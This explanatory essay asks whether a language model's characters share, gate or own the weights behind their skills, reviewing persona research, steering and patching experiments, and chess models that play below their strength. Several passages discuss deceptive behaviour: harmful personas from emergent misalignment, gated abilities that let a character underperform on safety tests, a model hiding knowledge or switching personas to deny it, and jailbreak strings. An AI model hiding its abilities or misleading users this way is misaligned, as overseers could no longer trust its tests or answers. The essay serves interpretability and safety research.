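# Do a language model's characters share the machinery behind its abilities?

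## What it means for characters to share or own a capability

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, one word or word fragment at a time. The same network can write in the voice of a patient tutor, a film villain or a ten-year-old. Researchers call such a voice a persona or character, meaning a pattern of traits, beliefs, goals and style that the model can write in. The network's capabilities are what it can do on a task when someone sets it up to do its best. They depend on its machinery, which consists of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computations it performs with them. Researchers have begun to look inside networks to test whether all the characters use the same machinery, but the question is still open.

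In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026), Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, that it was a kindergarten student. They then gave it a question from a high-school algebra exam: which of four expressions is a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30? In its reasoning before the answer, the model wrote that a real kindergartener might say "I don't know", compared this with giving "the correct solution wrapped in the persona's voice", and settled on the correct solution. It correctly chose x + 2, since substituting −2 for x gives 16 + 8 − 44 − 10 + 30 = 0, and its final reply announced the result with "Oh! It equals zero!" Larger models do much the same. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), six models playing fifth-graders, including GPT-5.4, averaged above 95% where real pupils averaged 69%.

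The transcript doesn't show what happened inside the network. The model may have factored this polynomial with the same weights it uses in its ordinary voice, with the child character affecting only the vocabulary. Or it may have stopped playing the child, done the algebra as its usual self, and resumed the character for the reply. The reasoning text, which mentions "the user" and "constraints", reads that way. A reply of "I don't know" would have been just as hard to interpret, because the words alone can't show whether the model had done the algebra.

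### How text prediction produces characters

A language model can learn to represent characters by learning to predict text, without anyone programming them in. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict text like this well, a network needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The network also learns skills this way. A document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution is hard to continue without a method for multiplying.

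Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made the argument earlier and tested it on a toy example, an encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another set, and the third believes both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling their authors. After five tokens of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. So one network wrote as all three types, and its internal state determined which. Neither measurement shows whether some of the network's units were used for only one type of author.

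A model with only this predictive training is a base model, and it will continue a text in whatever voice fits. In post-training, developers feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The Assistant becomes the model's default voice. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is still a character, which post-training selects and refines from what the base model had already learned, and the network behind it resembles an author. This comparison helps distinguish a character's limits from the model's. If a character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have included the error deliberately or may believe it.

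### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations.

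Each layer contains two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a head working on the last word of a sentence can fetch something from the third. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. They transform what they find there, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that they often retrieve facts. Both kinds of part add their output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

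*state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output*

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this sum as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but every part of the model reads from it and writes to it, and what one part writes stays there until a later part deletes it. The instruction "you are a kindergarten student" leaves traces in the sum that later parts can read, so the wiring would allow almost any step to depend on the character. Whether trained models use the wiring this way is an empirical question. The sum also makes experiments easier, since a researcher can isolate one part's contribution and check whether it changes when only the character changes.

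Single neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for a recognisable concept. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active patterns out of many thousands. Many features are directions, meaning fixed sets of amounts by which to raise or lower each activation. A persona vector is a direction that tracks a character trait, such as sycophancy, and induces that trait when researchers add it to the activations.

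A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step of computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a real intermediate step, though it also used some shortcut reasoning. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Nobody has mapped all the circuits in a large model, so researchers can't simply look through such a map for parts specific to one character.

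### Steering, ablation and patching

The experiments on characters rely on three ways of interfering with a model while it runs.

In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or change chosen neurons, and observe how the output shifts. If adding a "pirate" direction makes the model write like a pirate, the direction was enough to produce that effect in that context.

Ablation means removing a part of the model, usually by setting its activations to zero, and seeing what stops working. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a part is necessary across the examples tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context.

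Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving some activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and pasting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried the information about the landmark.

The choice of the two prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum identifies the parts that handle language, but it may miss the parts that recall the city, since these may work the same way in both runs. To study characters, a researcher can keep the question fixed and change only which character answers it. That comparison won't reveal parts that work the same way for both characters, so finding the shared machinery takes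 a second pair of prompts that varies the question.

### Shared, gated and owned

Suppose a model answers the Dallas question as the Assistant and again as a pirate. There are three simple hypotheses about the machinery behind the two answers.

- **Shared:** the same weights run for every persona. The pirate's answer goes through the same Texas step, and only the wording differs.
- **Gated:** the same weights exist for all personas, but the active persona determines whether they run or whether their result reaches the output.
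- **Owned:** each persona has weights of its own for the task. The pirate has a separate route from Dallas to Austin.

The owned hypothesis seems most natural for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, but it could also be true of an ordinary network.

Some notation makes the predictions exact. Let A(p, t) be the accuracy of persona p on task t. Let D(p, t, S) be the drop in that accuracy when a researcher removes part S, so that D(p, t, S) equals A(p, t) in the intact model minus A(p, t) without S. For two personas, p₁ and p₂:

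| Hypothesis | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Shared | D(p₁, t, S) ≈ D(p₂, t, S), whichever part S the researcher removes |
| Gated | A(p₁, t) is low and A(p₂, t) is high, but A(p₁, t) recovers without new training when the researcher opens the gate by other means |
| Owned | Removing S₁ hurts only p₁, and removing S₂ hurts only p₂ |

The test is harder to run than the table suggests. Removing a part that the network needs for reading any text will hurt every persona equally, which isn't evidence about the skill in question. S therefore has to be specific, meaning that its removal damages task t and spares most other tasks. The personas' starting scores also affect the result. On a four-option exam, a persona that guesses gets about 25%, and removing the algebra machinery can hardly lower that. D would then be near zero for the weak persona and large for the strong one, which looks like half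 of the owned pattern, but a closed gate would produce exactly the same numbers. Evidence for the owned hypothesis therefore requires both personas to be good at the task beforehand and the damage to run in both directions.

Networks also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. In one study, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. So a part can matter a great deal and still show a small D. If the backups work better under one persona than under another, a researcher could mistake shared machinery for machinery that belongs to one persona.

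A gate can even make D negative, because removing the gate raises accuracy. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports a similar case. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, had put a thin "wrapper" over a skill that appeared to have been erased, and pruning a few neurons restored the original accuracy. The experiment involved no characters, so it shows only that training can produce gates and that a score of zero on a task is weak evidence that the skill is gone.

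Each of the three hypotheses might be true of some capabilities and not others. For example, arithmetic might be shared while knowledge of recent events is gated. Sharing can also be partial, and Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found mixed results of this kind for preferences. They looked for a direction that tracks which tasks the Assistant prefers, then applied it to other personas. When they added the direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from a rival's, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time, on average across six personas, compared with about 5% when they reversed the signs. The direction also predicted the choices of an "evil" persona (a correlation of 0.24), although that persona's preferences ran slightly opposite to the Assistant's. But a direction fitted to one persona kept a bias towards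 that persona. Preferences aren't skills, so we can't assume the result applies to algebra, but it makes a complete separation between characters look less likely.

### Stored, running, reaching the output

Arguments about what a character "can" do often mix up three questions. The first is whether the skill is stored in the weights, so that the model can perform the task under some condition. The second is whether the relevant computation runs on a given prompt with that character active. The third is whether, if it runs, its result reaches the output.

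Marks and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical base model that can write as Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Training could produce a lying Alice, who knows the results and pretends not to. It could also produce a model that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob honestly doesn't know. In both cases the reader sees the same denial and the model still stores the facts. A natural guess is that under Alice the recall runs and something blocks the result, while under Bob it never starts. The gated hypothesis covers both cases, so evidence for a gate doesn't show whether the gate acts before recall or after it.

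Each question needs different evidence. If the model succeeds under any persona, the skill is stored. Failure under one persona is weak evidence that it isn't, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't verify that it is absent. Researchers check whether a computation runs by reading the activations, for example with the logit lens, which converts the state at a middle layer into the closest word. If the correct answer appears in the middle layers but the character gives a wrong one, that would suggest the recall ran. However, Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite such an answer, and that the model may not use a word the lens can read. To find out whether the result influences the output, researchers have to intervene, by patching or ablation.

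### Why the answer matters for misaligned characters

Training a capable model on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code, can bring out a broadly harmful character, which researchers call emergent misalignment. How dangerous that character is depends partly on how much of the model's competence it can use. If the machinery is shared, the harmful character can plan and write code about as well as the Assistant, and tests of the Assistant's abilities give a fair estimate of the threat. If characters own their machinery, the harmful one may be much weaker, and engineers might be able to remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Gating can make a safety test misleading, because the character could score poorly and then do far better once a different prompt or a little more training opens the gate.

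## The case that all characters run on the same machinery

One argument for shared machinery starts from where the training text came from. People with very different beliefs and goals wrote it, but they described one world in a common language. Andreas models their writing as a process in three steps. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I about what to communicate, and turns that intention into an utterance U. Summing over everything the reader can't see gives the probability of a piece of text:

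*p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I)*

A language model learns a smoothed version of p(U). In this formula, writers differ only in their values of B and D, and they all share the rules that lead from beliefs to intentions and from intentions to words. If a network copied this structure, it would need only one set of parts for those rules, and a character would be a setting of B and D that the network supplies to those parts.

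Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text. The formula describes writers, so a network could produce the same probabilities with separate parts for each type of writer.

Andreas reviews two experiments that fit the view that characters share the same machinery. In one, Radford and colleagues trained an older kind of network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews, sometimes staying on the same topic, such as a pair of pants. The same network wrote both kinds of review, with only that unit set differently. But an opinion about a product is a very limited kind of character,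 and the experiment didn't measure any skill.

The other experiment comes closer to testing capability. Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model must already have stored the facts that the professor got right and the conspiracy theorist got wrong. This is evidence against the idea that the model lacks the knowledge when it plays the weaker character, but a gate would produce the same scores.

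### The simulator and its characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes its terms from a forum essay of the previous year. The "simulator" is the network plus the procedure that draws one token after another from the network's predictions. The characters are "simulacra", which exist only while the simulator runs.

They compare the simulator to an improvising performer who hasn't yet settled on a part. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. At the end, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because no object was fixed at the start. Similarly, the simulator keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

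A user can describe a character that no one has written before, and the model will play it immediately, even though no weights were set aside for it. This makes it hard to believe that every character has its own machinery. The argument is weaker for a character the model has played millions of times in training, such as the Assistant, because training could have dedicated some weights to it.

According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator's capacity is "at least the sum of the capacities of all the simulacra". This would be true if the characters shared machinery, but also if the network had a separate section for each character. They explicitly decline to take a position on whether characters have representations inside the network. They also limit the paper to base models and warn that the line between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after fine-tuning.

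### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to post-trained models. In their account, pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Post-training then treats each example, a prompt x with a desired reply y, as evidence about who the Assistant is. They put the rule in words, but it amounts to Bayes' theorem:

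*P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)*

For example, training on replies that contain planted security holes makes malicious personas more probable, because they are more likely to write such code. In the strictest version of this view, training changes only how probable each persona is, so each would still write the same things with the same skill.

Marks and colleagues hold a less strict version of this view. In their summary for general readers, they place the refinement "roughly within the space of existing personas", and in the full document they allow for new skills. No persona from pre-training knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools, so the network has to learn it in post-training. They describe this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the syntax, but don't discuss whether a pirate character could then use it too.

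The author analogy suggests that a model's characters could share the machinery behind its abilities, since a novelist who learns some chemistry can give that knowledge to any character. Marks and colleagues rely on this analogy in one of their examples. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make an assistant comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings work by giving the network information about the Assistant's character. They think the strings exploit a bug in the network, and compare this to changing a character's behaviour by getting the author drunk.

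Marks and colleagues' "operating system" view is the closest their document comes to describing shared machinery. It treats the network as a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant as a person inside the simulation. The engine doesn't puppet the Assistant, just as the laws of physics don't puppet people. A looser version allows post-training to add light changes, such as a filter that all simulated content passes through. This view is at one end of a range of views about whether the network has goals of its own. In between is a "router" view, in which a simple mechanism picks the persona. At the other end is the "shoggoth" view, in which the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Marks and colleagues say they are uncertain which view is right.

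Marks and colleagues ask where agency lies, and by agency they roughly mean preferring some futures, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring the preferred futures about. They want to know whose goals drive the output, and they don't address which circuits do the multiplication. Extending the comparison to that question would be speculative. Programs on a computer call the same routines to add numbers or read files, and perhaps characters do too.

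The document's most mechanistic passage describes hypothetical "persona submodules" that contain the logic for simulating personas and power all goal-directed behaviour, while the other circuitry has no goals. The text leaves the term ambiguous. It could mean one module per character, which would be close to the owned hypothesis. It could equally mean separate modules for goals, beliefs and so on, with every character using all of them.

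### The argument from reuse

Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect characters to share machinery. To predict text about many people pursuing many goals, a network has to learn, in general, what someone with given goals and beliefs would do next. They call this ability a sort of "meta-agency", because the network can apply it to whatever goals and beliefs appear in the text. Post-training then trains the network to act as a helpful, knowledgeable conversational partner, a kind of person already found in the pre-training text. Adjusting the existing ability to fit this role is simpler than building a second system for pursuing goals.

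They add that deep learning probably favours reuse in general, and compare it to evolution. Vertebrates adapted one ancestral forelimb for different purposes rather than evolving a second design from scratch.

The argument also applies to skills. A network that can already multiply when it continues a textbook would gain little from learning a second method for when it plays a pirate. This is probably the best reason to expect characters to share capabilities, although Marks and colleagues use it only to argue that the Assistant's agency comes from personas. The forelimb comparison is less helpful here, because a bat's wing and a human arm have a common origin but are now separate limbs, and breaking one does nothing to the other. Characters could likewise have started from common machinery that later diverged into separate copies.

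Researchers have direct evidence that models reuse features, though it mostly covers traits and situations. A feature in Claude Opus 4.5 that researchers label "holding back one's true thoughts" activates both when the model fails to reveal information it has and when it processes stories about people hiding their feelings. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also usually work well on its post-trained version. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers find more reused features because those may be easier to interpret.

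Training the Assistant can also affect text in other voices. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the model would work out a dice probability, a task it likes, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants it systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", meaning training strengthened the Assistant's traits in every voice. That would make sense if the voices share parts, but they point out that a network with preferences of its own would also favour those outcomes.

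Whether characters share the machinery behind a skill depends largely on how much post-training adds. Base models can write good code but often don't, since they predict what is likely and much of the code on the internet is poor. If post-training mostly brings out abilities like this, the Assistant's skills come from machinery the base model already used to predict text by many authors. The evidence Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. One group found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. When a skill is new and the model has practised it only as the Assistant, the argument from reuse gives much less reason to think that other characters have it.

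### Odd mistakes

Capable assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A knowledgeable human wouldn't make these errors, so they seem to count against the idea that the Assistant is a human-like character. Marks and colleagues reply that the character has human-like intentions, such as trying to count the letters correctly, but the network's abilities limit how well it can carry them out.

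They explain a stranger case in a similar way. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its reply by calling the sum incorrect and then reversed itself. Their best guess is that the network was trying to combine two ideas of the Assistant, as a character who answers "No" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic and as one who knows the answer. They liken it to an actor with contradictory stage directions.

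If this account is right, characters differ in their goals, beliefs and style but use the same machinery for their abilities, so none can be more capable than the network. Calling a character a genius may bring out more of what the network can do, as "Professor Smith" did, but it can't add a skill the network lacks. Shanahan and colleagues give an example of the same limit on knowledge. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, even an honest and helpful character will name France as the champions.

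The weakness of the persona selection model is that it is compatible with almost any mistake, because either the author intended the error or the author couldn't do better. Marks and colleagues would count an error against the account only if the text served some purpose other than portraying the character. A list of wrong answers, however odd, is therefore a poor test of the account.

### An author can hold back

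The main objection is that even if all the characters have a single author, authors often write characters less able than themselves. Shared machinery therefore wouldn't guarantee equal performance. Andreas gives a small example from a version of GPT-3. The prompt describes Pat watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then adds that Pat is wrong because a vacuum has no air resistance. The model could clearly produce the right physics, but we can't tell from the text whether it used that physics to write Pat's wrong guess.

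How much the network has to calculate to write a character's wrong answer probably depends on the mistake. Suppose a child character has to multiply 347 by 28, which makes 9,716. If the child shouts "a million!", the network needn't have multiplied anything. But if the child multiplies by 8 and by 2 correctly and forgets that the 2 stands for 20, the answer is 2,776 + 694 = 3,470, and the network has to do most of the real calculation to write it.

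Both cases are forms of gating, so the objection doesn't support separate machinery for each character. It does mean that nobody can infer a character's competence from the shared machinery alone. The objection is also less reassuring about misaligned characters than it might seem, because the author who has a reason to hold back when writing a kindergartener has no such reason when the text presents a villain as brilliant.

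Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to tell deliberate falsehoods from honest errors without looking inside the network. Both tend to stay the same when the user regenerates the reply, whereas made-up answers vary. Asking the same question in a different context is likely to expose a deliberate falsehood. For characters, that would mean asking a second persona that has no reason to answer falsely.

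### What the view predicts

Marks and colleagues don't make predictions about skills, but the strong version of the shared-machinery view implies several. If two characters are both good at algebra, ablation should harm their performance equally, and they should tend to fail on the same questions because their ability has the same upper limit. A pirate character should be able to use a skill that developers teach only in the Assistant's voice, such as the tool-calling syntax, as soon as the story gives the pirate a reason to. And when a less capable character makes a realistic mistake, researchers should find the steps of the correct calculation inside the network.

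The result most damaging to the view that all characters run on the same machinery would be that each character's algebra depends on a different part of the model. It would also count against the view if only the Assistant used a new skill, even when the prompt made clear that another character had every reason to use it. If the correct steps were missing whenever a weak character spoke, the characters could still share the machinery, but it would not run for all of them.

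The answer may also change as developers train models differently. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make models less similar to their base models and give them more opportunity to develop agency that belongs to no persona. They hadn't noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think this could plausibly happen.

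## The case that the active character decides which machinery runs

Much of the text that language models learn from is by beginners, careless writers and people who were wrong. A model that always gave its own best answer would predict this text badly, because it would miss the writers' mistakes. The argument for gating is that training should therefore reward a model for working out who is speaking before it answers.

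Chess makes the incentive easy to calculate. Suppose that in some position strong players find the best move 90% of the time and novices find it 15% of the time, that everyone who misses it makes the same blunder, and that half the games in the training data are between novices. The usual training penalty is −ln P(the move played), averaged over the data:

| What the network predicts | Average penalty |
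|---|---|
| 90% on the best move, whoever is playing | 1.15 |
| 52.5% on the best move, whoever is playing | 0.69 |
| 90% for strong players, 15% for novices | 0.37 |

So a network that can tell novices from strong players has a large advantage. But the penalty depends only on the final prediction, so the network is rewarded equally for predicting the blunder whether or not it also searches for a better move. Perhaps an unused best move takes up room in the residual stream that other information could use, in which case training would somewhat favor suppressing it early.

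### Chess models that play below their strength

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes what looks like such a gate. Some games began with 20 random moves, which makes the players look weak. A classifier that estimates player skill from the activations rated 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding a "skill" direction to the activations made both tested models win significantly more often from these positions. The models had received no further chess training, so they must have been playing below their strength before.

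In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a network when it plays as a weaker player. The network was Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves and takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Then they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from its activations. The probes were about 96% accurate, with little difference between the novice and expert settings.

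Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained this layer only on activations from the highest rating, so the novice activations must have contained much of the same information in a similar form. The retrained layers may also have learned some chess, since each specialised in one concept and did much worse on others. Steering avoids this problem because it doesn't change Maia-2's weights. Amplifying features related to the relevant concept raised the share of best moves to 43%, compared with 16% for random steering.

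In Maia-2, the gate seems to mostly affect how the network uses the information it has computed about the board. The gate could work differently in a language model, because a language model has to infer a speaker's ability from the text, while Maia-2 receives the rating directly.

Gating predicts that a weak character's score will rise when researchers find what keeps the machinery off and reverse it. It doesn't predict any difference between two characters who are both supposed to be good at a task, so a brilliant villain and a helpful Assistant could run exactly the same machinery.

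### Alice, Bob and the 2024 Olympics

A gate can also work by changing which character speaks. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could write a character, Alice, who lies about what she knows, or it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches, no character is lying, but the system still misleads the user.

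Suppose a user asks who won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. If Alice is lying, the network should represent the speaker as Alice throughout, retrieve the winner's name and then replace it with a denial. Features related to concealment should be active. If the model has switched characters, the words "2024 Olympics" should change its representation of the speaker. It should then produce the denial as it would for any question about events after 2020, with no sign of concealment.

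These differences suggest some tests. A user could ask about the Olympics and an unrelated event from 2023 in the same message. A lying Alice would answer the question about 2023, but Bob couldn't. Researchers could also copy the representation of Alice into the run and see whether the winner's name comes back. One reader of Marks and colleagues' post suggested training a probe on cases where the Assistant lies and checking whether it also detects the switch. If the probe doesn't, a lie detector built this way would miss this kind of deception. Another reader pointed out that training a model to change persona on a cue is very easy, so researchers could build a switching model to test this.

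The winner's name may appear in the activations even if Alice is not lying. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it named "Bob". Probes trained on Alice's prompts could usually still recover the correct answer from the middle layers when the prompt named Bob.

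In one of their tasks, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob just looks for a negation word such as "not", and his name comes at the start of the prompt, so the network could have skipped the real reasoning. Even so, a probe trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones recovered 83% of the gap between tracking Bob's answers and tracking the truth. The figure for an addition task was 74%, but in that task Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, and the network can't apply that rule without computing the true sum.

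So the network apparently computed the right answer even when Bob didn't need it. These Bobs came from light fine-tuning, and a Bob learned from a huge amount of pre-2020 text might be different. But if he works the same way, the winner's name would appear in the activations whether the model lies or switches characters. Researchers would then have to tell the two apart by looking at how the network represents the speaker.

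### A selector that picks characters

Marks and colleagues use the Olympics example to illustrate the router view, in which post-training adds a mechanism that selects which persona speaks. If developers train a model to maximise engagement, for instance, this mechanism could in effect search for a persona that the user finds engaging. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

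Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to have three limitations. It would be simple compared with the personas it selects. It might not work in situations very unlike its training, so its "goal" would probably be easy to predict from that training. And it could produce output only through a persona. When a reader asked why there couldn't be a continuum between this simple router and a sophisticated alien agent, Marks and colleagues replied that they hadn't meant to rule one out. A sophisticated router would have abilities that belong to none of the characters, and testing the characters one at a time could miss those abilities.

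The router view is about choosing characters and leaves open whether they share weights. This router is unrelated to the one in a mixture-of-experts model. Another reply to the post quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario about future AI development, which describes "author simulator" circuitry that can imitate any author and separate circuitry that selects which author to imitate. That design has a selector, but all the characters use the same machinery.

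If there is a selector, behaviour should switch abruptly from one coherent character to another at the cue. A third reader asked what happens when a prompt contains several overlapping sets of rules. Mistakes should look like bad judgement if the active character chooses between them, whereas a mechanical procedure should drop rules whether or not that suits the character.

A character could also influence reasoning without switching any machinery on or off. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay replying to Marks and colleagues, describes a simple way for a model to reason, in which the model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes a different one, and eventually picks the best. The essay argues that the circuits for this have nothing to do with personas, but that the persona affects which answers the model proposes and which one it picks. For example, if a baby is between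 a robot and the coffee machine, a friendly character won't propose kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea if it comes up. A malicious character would reason just as well but make different choices.

### Characters assembled from common parts

Another proposal falls between sharing and gating. The network may store psychological parts, such as anxiety, patience or ambition, rather than whole characters, and combine the parts that fit a character's description. A nervous but careful surgeon would then use the same "careful" part as a careful accountant. All characters would draw on the same set of parts, each using a different selection.

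Some evidence for this comes from how models represent traits. Marks and colleagues cite work that broke down a persona vector for "evil" into finer features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that personality traits correspond to directions roughly at right angles to one another, so adding one should have little effect on the others. On one personality benchmark, controlling a model with these directions worked as well as fine-tuning it. *Persona Cartography Charting Language Model Personality* describes small add-on sets of weights, each trained for one trait, which researchers can strengthen or combine with predictable results.

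This would explain how a model can immediately play a character that a user has just invented. It also predicts that removing a trait would mainly harm the characters that have it. If researchers removed the "careful" part, the surgeon and the accountant should both make more errors, while a careless poet should be mostly unaffected. But the evidence so far is about personality. Even if carefulness affects how well a character does algebra, the ability to do algebra may not be a part that characters can include or leave out.

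### Characters with weights of their own

The strongest version of this view is that each character has its own part of the network. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* that models contain "persona-specialized subnetworks". They treat personas as "pre-existing circuits to be discovered and isolated" by removing the other weights. They start from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains much smaller subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can perform as well as the whole. They propose that one model contains several of these, each for a different persona.

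The personas Ye and colleagues study are mostly personality types and tendencies, such as introversion or seeking power. They report that the subnetworks express these well and score almost as high as the full model on general tests. This is compatible with a lot of sharing. If each of two subnetworks keeps 60% of the weights, at least 20% of the weights must be in both, and Ye and colleagues say they expect overlap. They compare personas to the way people behave differently with teachers and friends, which they call "flexible reconfigurations of the same underlying cognitive system". That sounds closer to the assembled view than to separate ownership.

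A character has its own machinery for a skill such as multiplication only if damage to its skill would leave the other characters' skill intact. Separate machinery is most plausible for characters that appear very often in training.

Each character could also have its own knowledge. A commenter on *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* argues that a persona from pre-training should know only what it knew in the text where it appeared, though some knowledge might leak between personas. A Victorian botanist would then know nothing about DNA. But the botanist could appear just as ignorant if all the characters shared the same knowledge and a gate blocked the botanist's access to the part about DNA.

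### Points in dispute

The shared, gated and owned views make different predictions on five points. The assembled view mostly agrees with the shared view about weights, but it predicts that changing a character's traits will affect how well the character performs.

| Point | Shared | Gated | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pressure | Reusing one method is easier than learning a second | Predicting weak speakers rewards switches | Common characters benefit from having their own weights |
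| What trait directions alter | Goals and style, but not skill | Sometimes skill as well, by opening or closing a gate | Which character's weights do the work |
| Separability of weights | Removing a skill from one character removes it from all | Researchers can remove a character's gate separately, but not its skill | Researchers can remove one character's skill and leave the others' intact |
| Routing | A task uses the same parts whoever is speaking | Some of those parts stay inactive, or their results go unused, for weak characters | The same task goes to different parts for different characters |
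| Performance in role | Equally able characters get similar scores and fail on similar questions | Weak characters score low, then recover when the gate opens | Characters meant to be equally able can differ, and changing the prompt doesn't close the gap |

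## Whether training pushes characters to share weights

Training pressure is the easiest of the disputed points to quantify. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill such as algebra needs C = 100 million weights, each character's own traits need another s = 10,000, and the model can write P = 10,000 characters.

| Arrangement | Formula | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every character has its own copy of the skill | P(C + s) | about 1 trillion |
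| All characters share one copy | C + Ps | 200 million |
| One shared copy, plus a gate of 1,000 weights per character | C + P(s + 1,000) | 210 million |
| Three copies of the skill | 3C + Ps | 400 million |

Giving every character a separate copy takes about 5,000 times as many weights as sharing. Nearly all of that difference comes from the size of the skill, so the argument is much weaker for small habits. If C were only 1,000, perhaps enough for a catchphrase, separate copies would need 110 million weights and sharing would need 100 million.

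A gate needs so few weights that the number of weights is no reason to prefer the shared hypothesis over the gated one. A few extra copies of an ability would also use only a small share of the weights. In a model with 100 billion weights, a separate copy of the machinery for algebra, used only by the Assistant, would take up 0.1% of the total.

A more basic problem is that sharing weights doesn't reduce their number, because developers fix it before training. Training adjusts the weights to predict text better, so giving characters separate copies of the same machinery is a disadvantage only if those weights could have improved the predictions in some other way.

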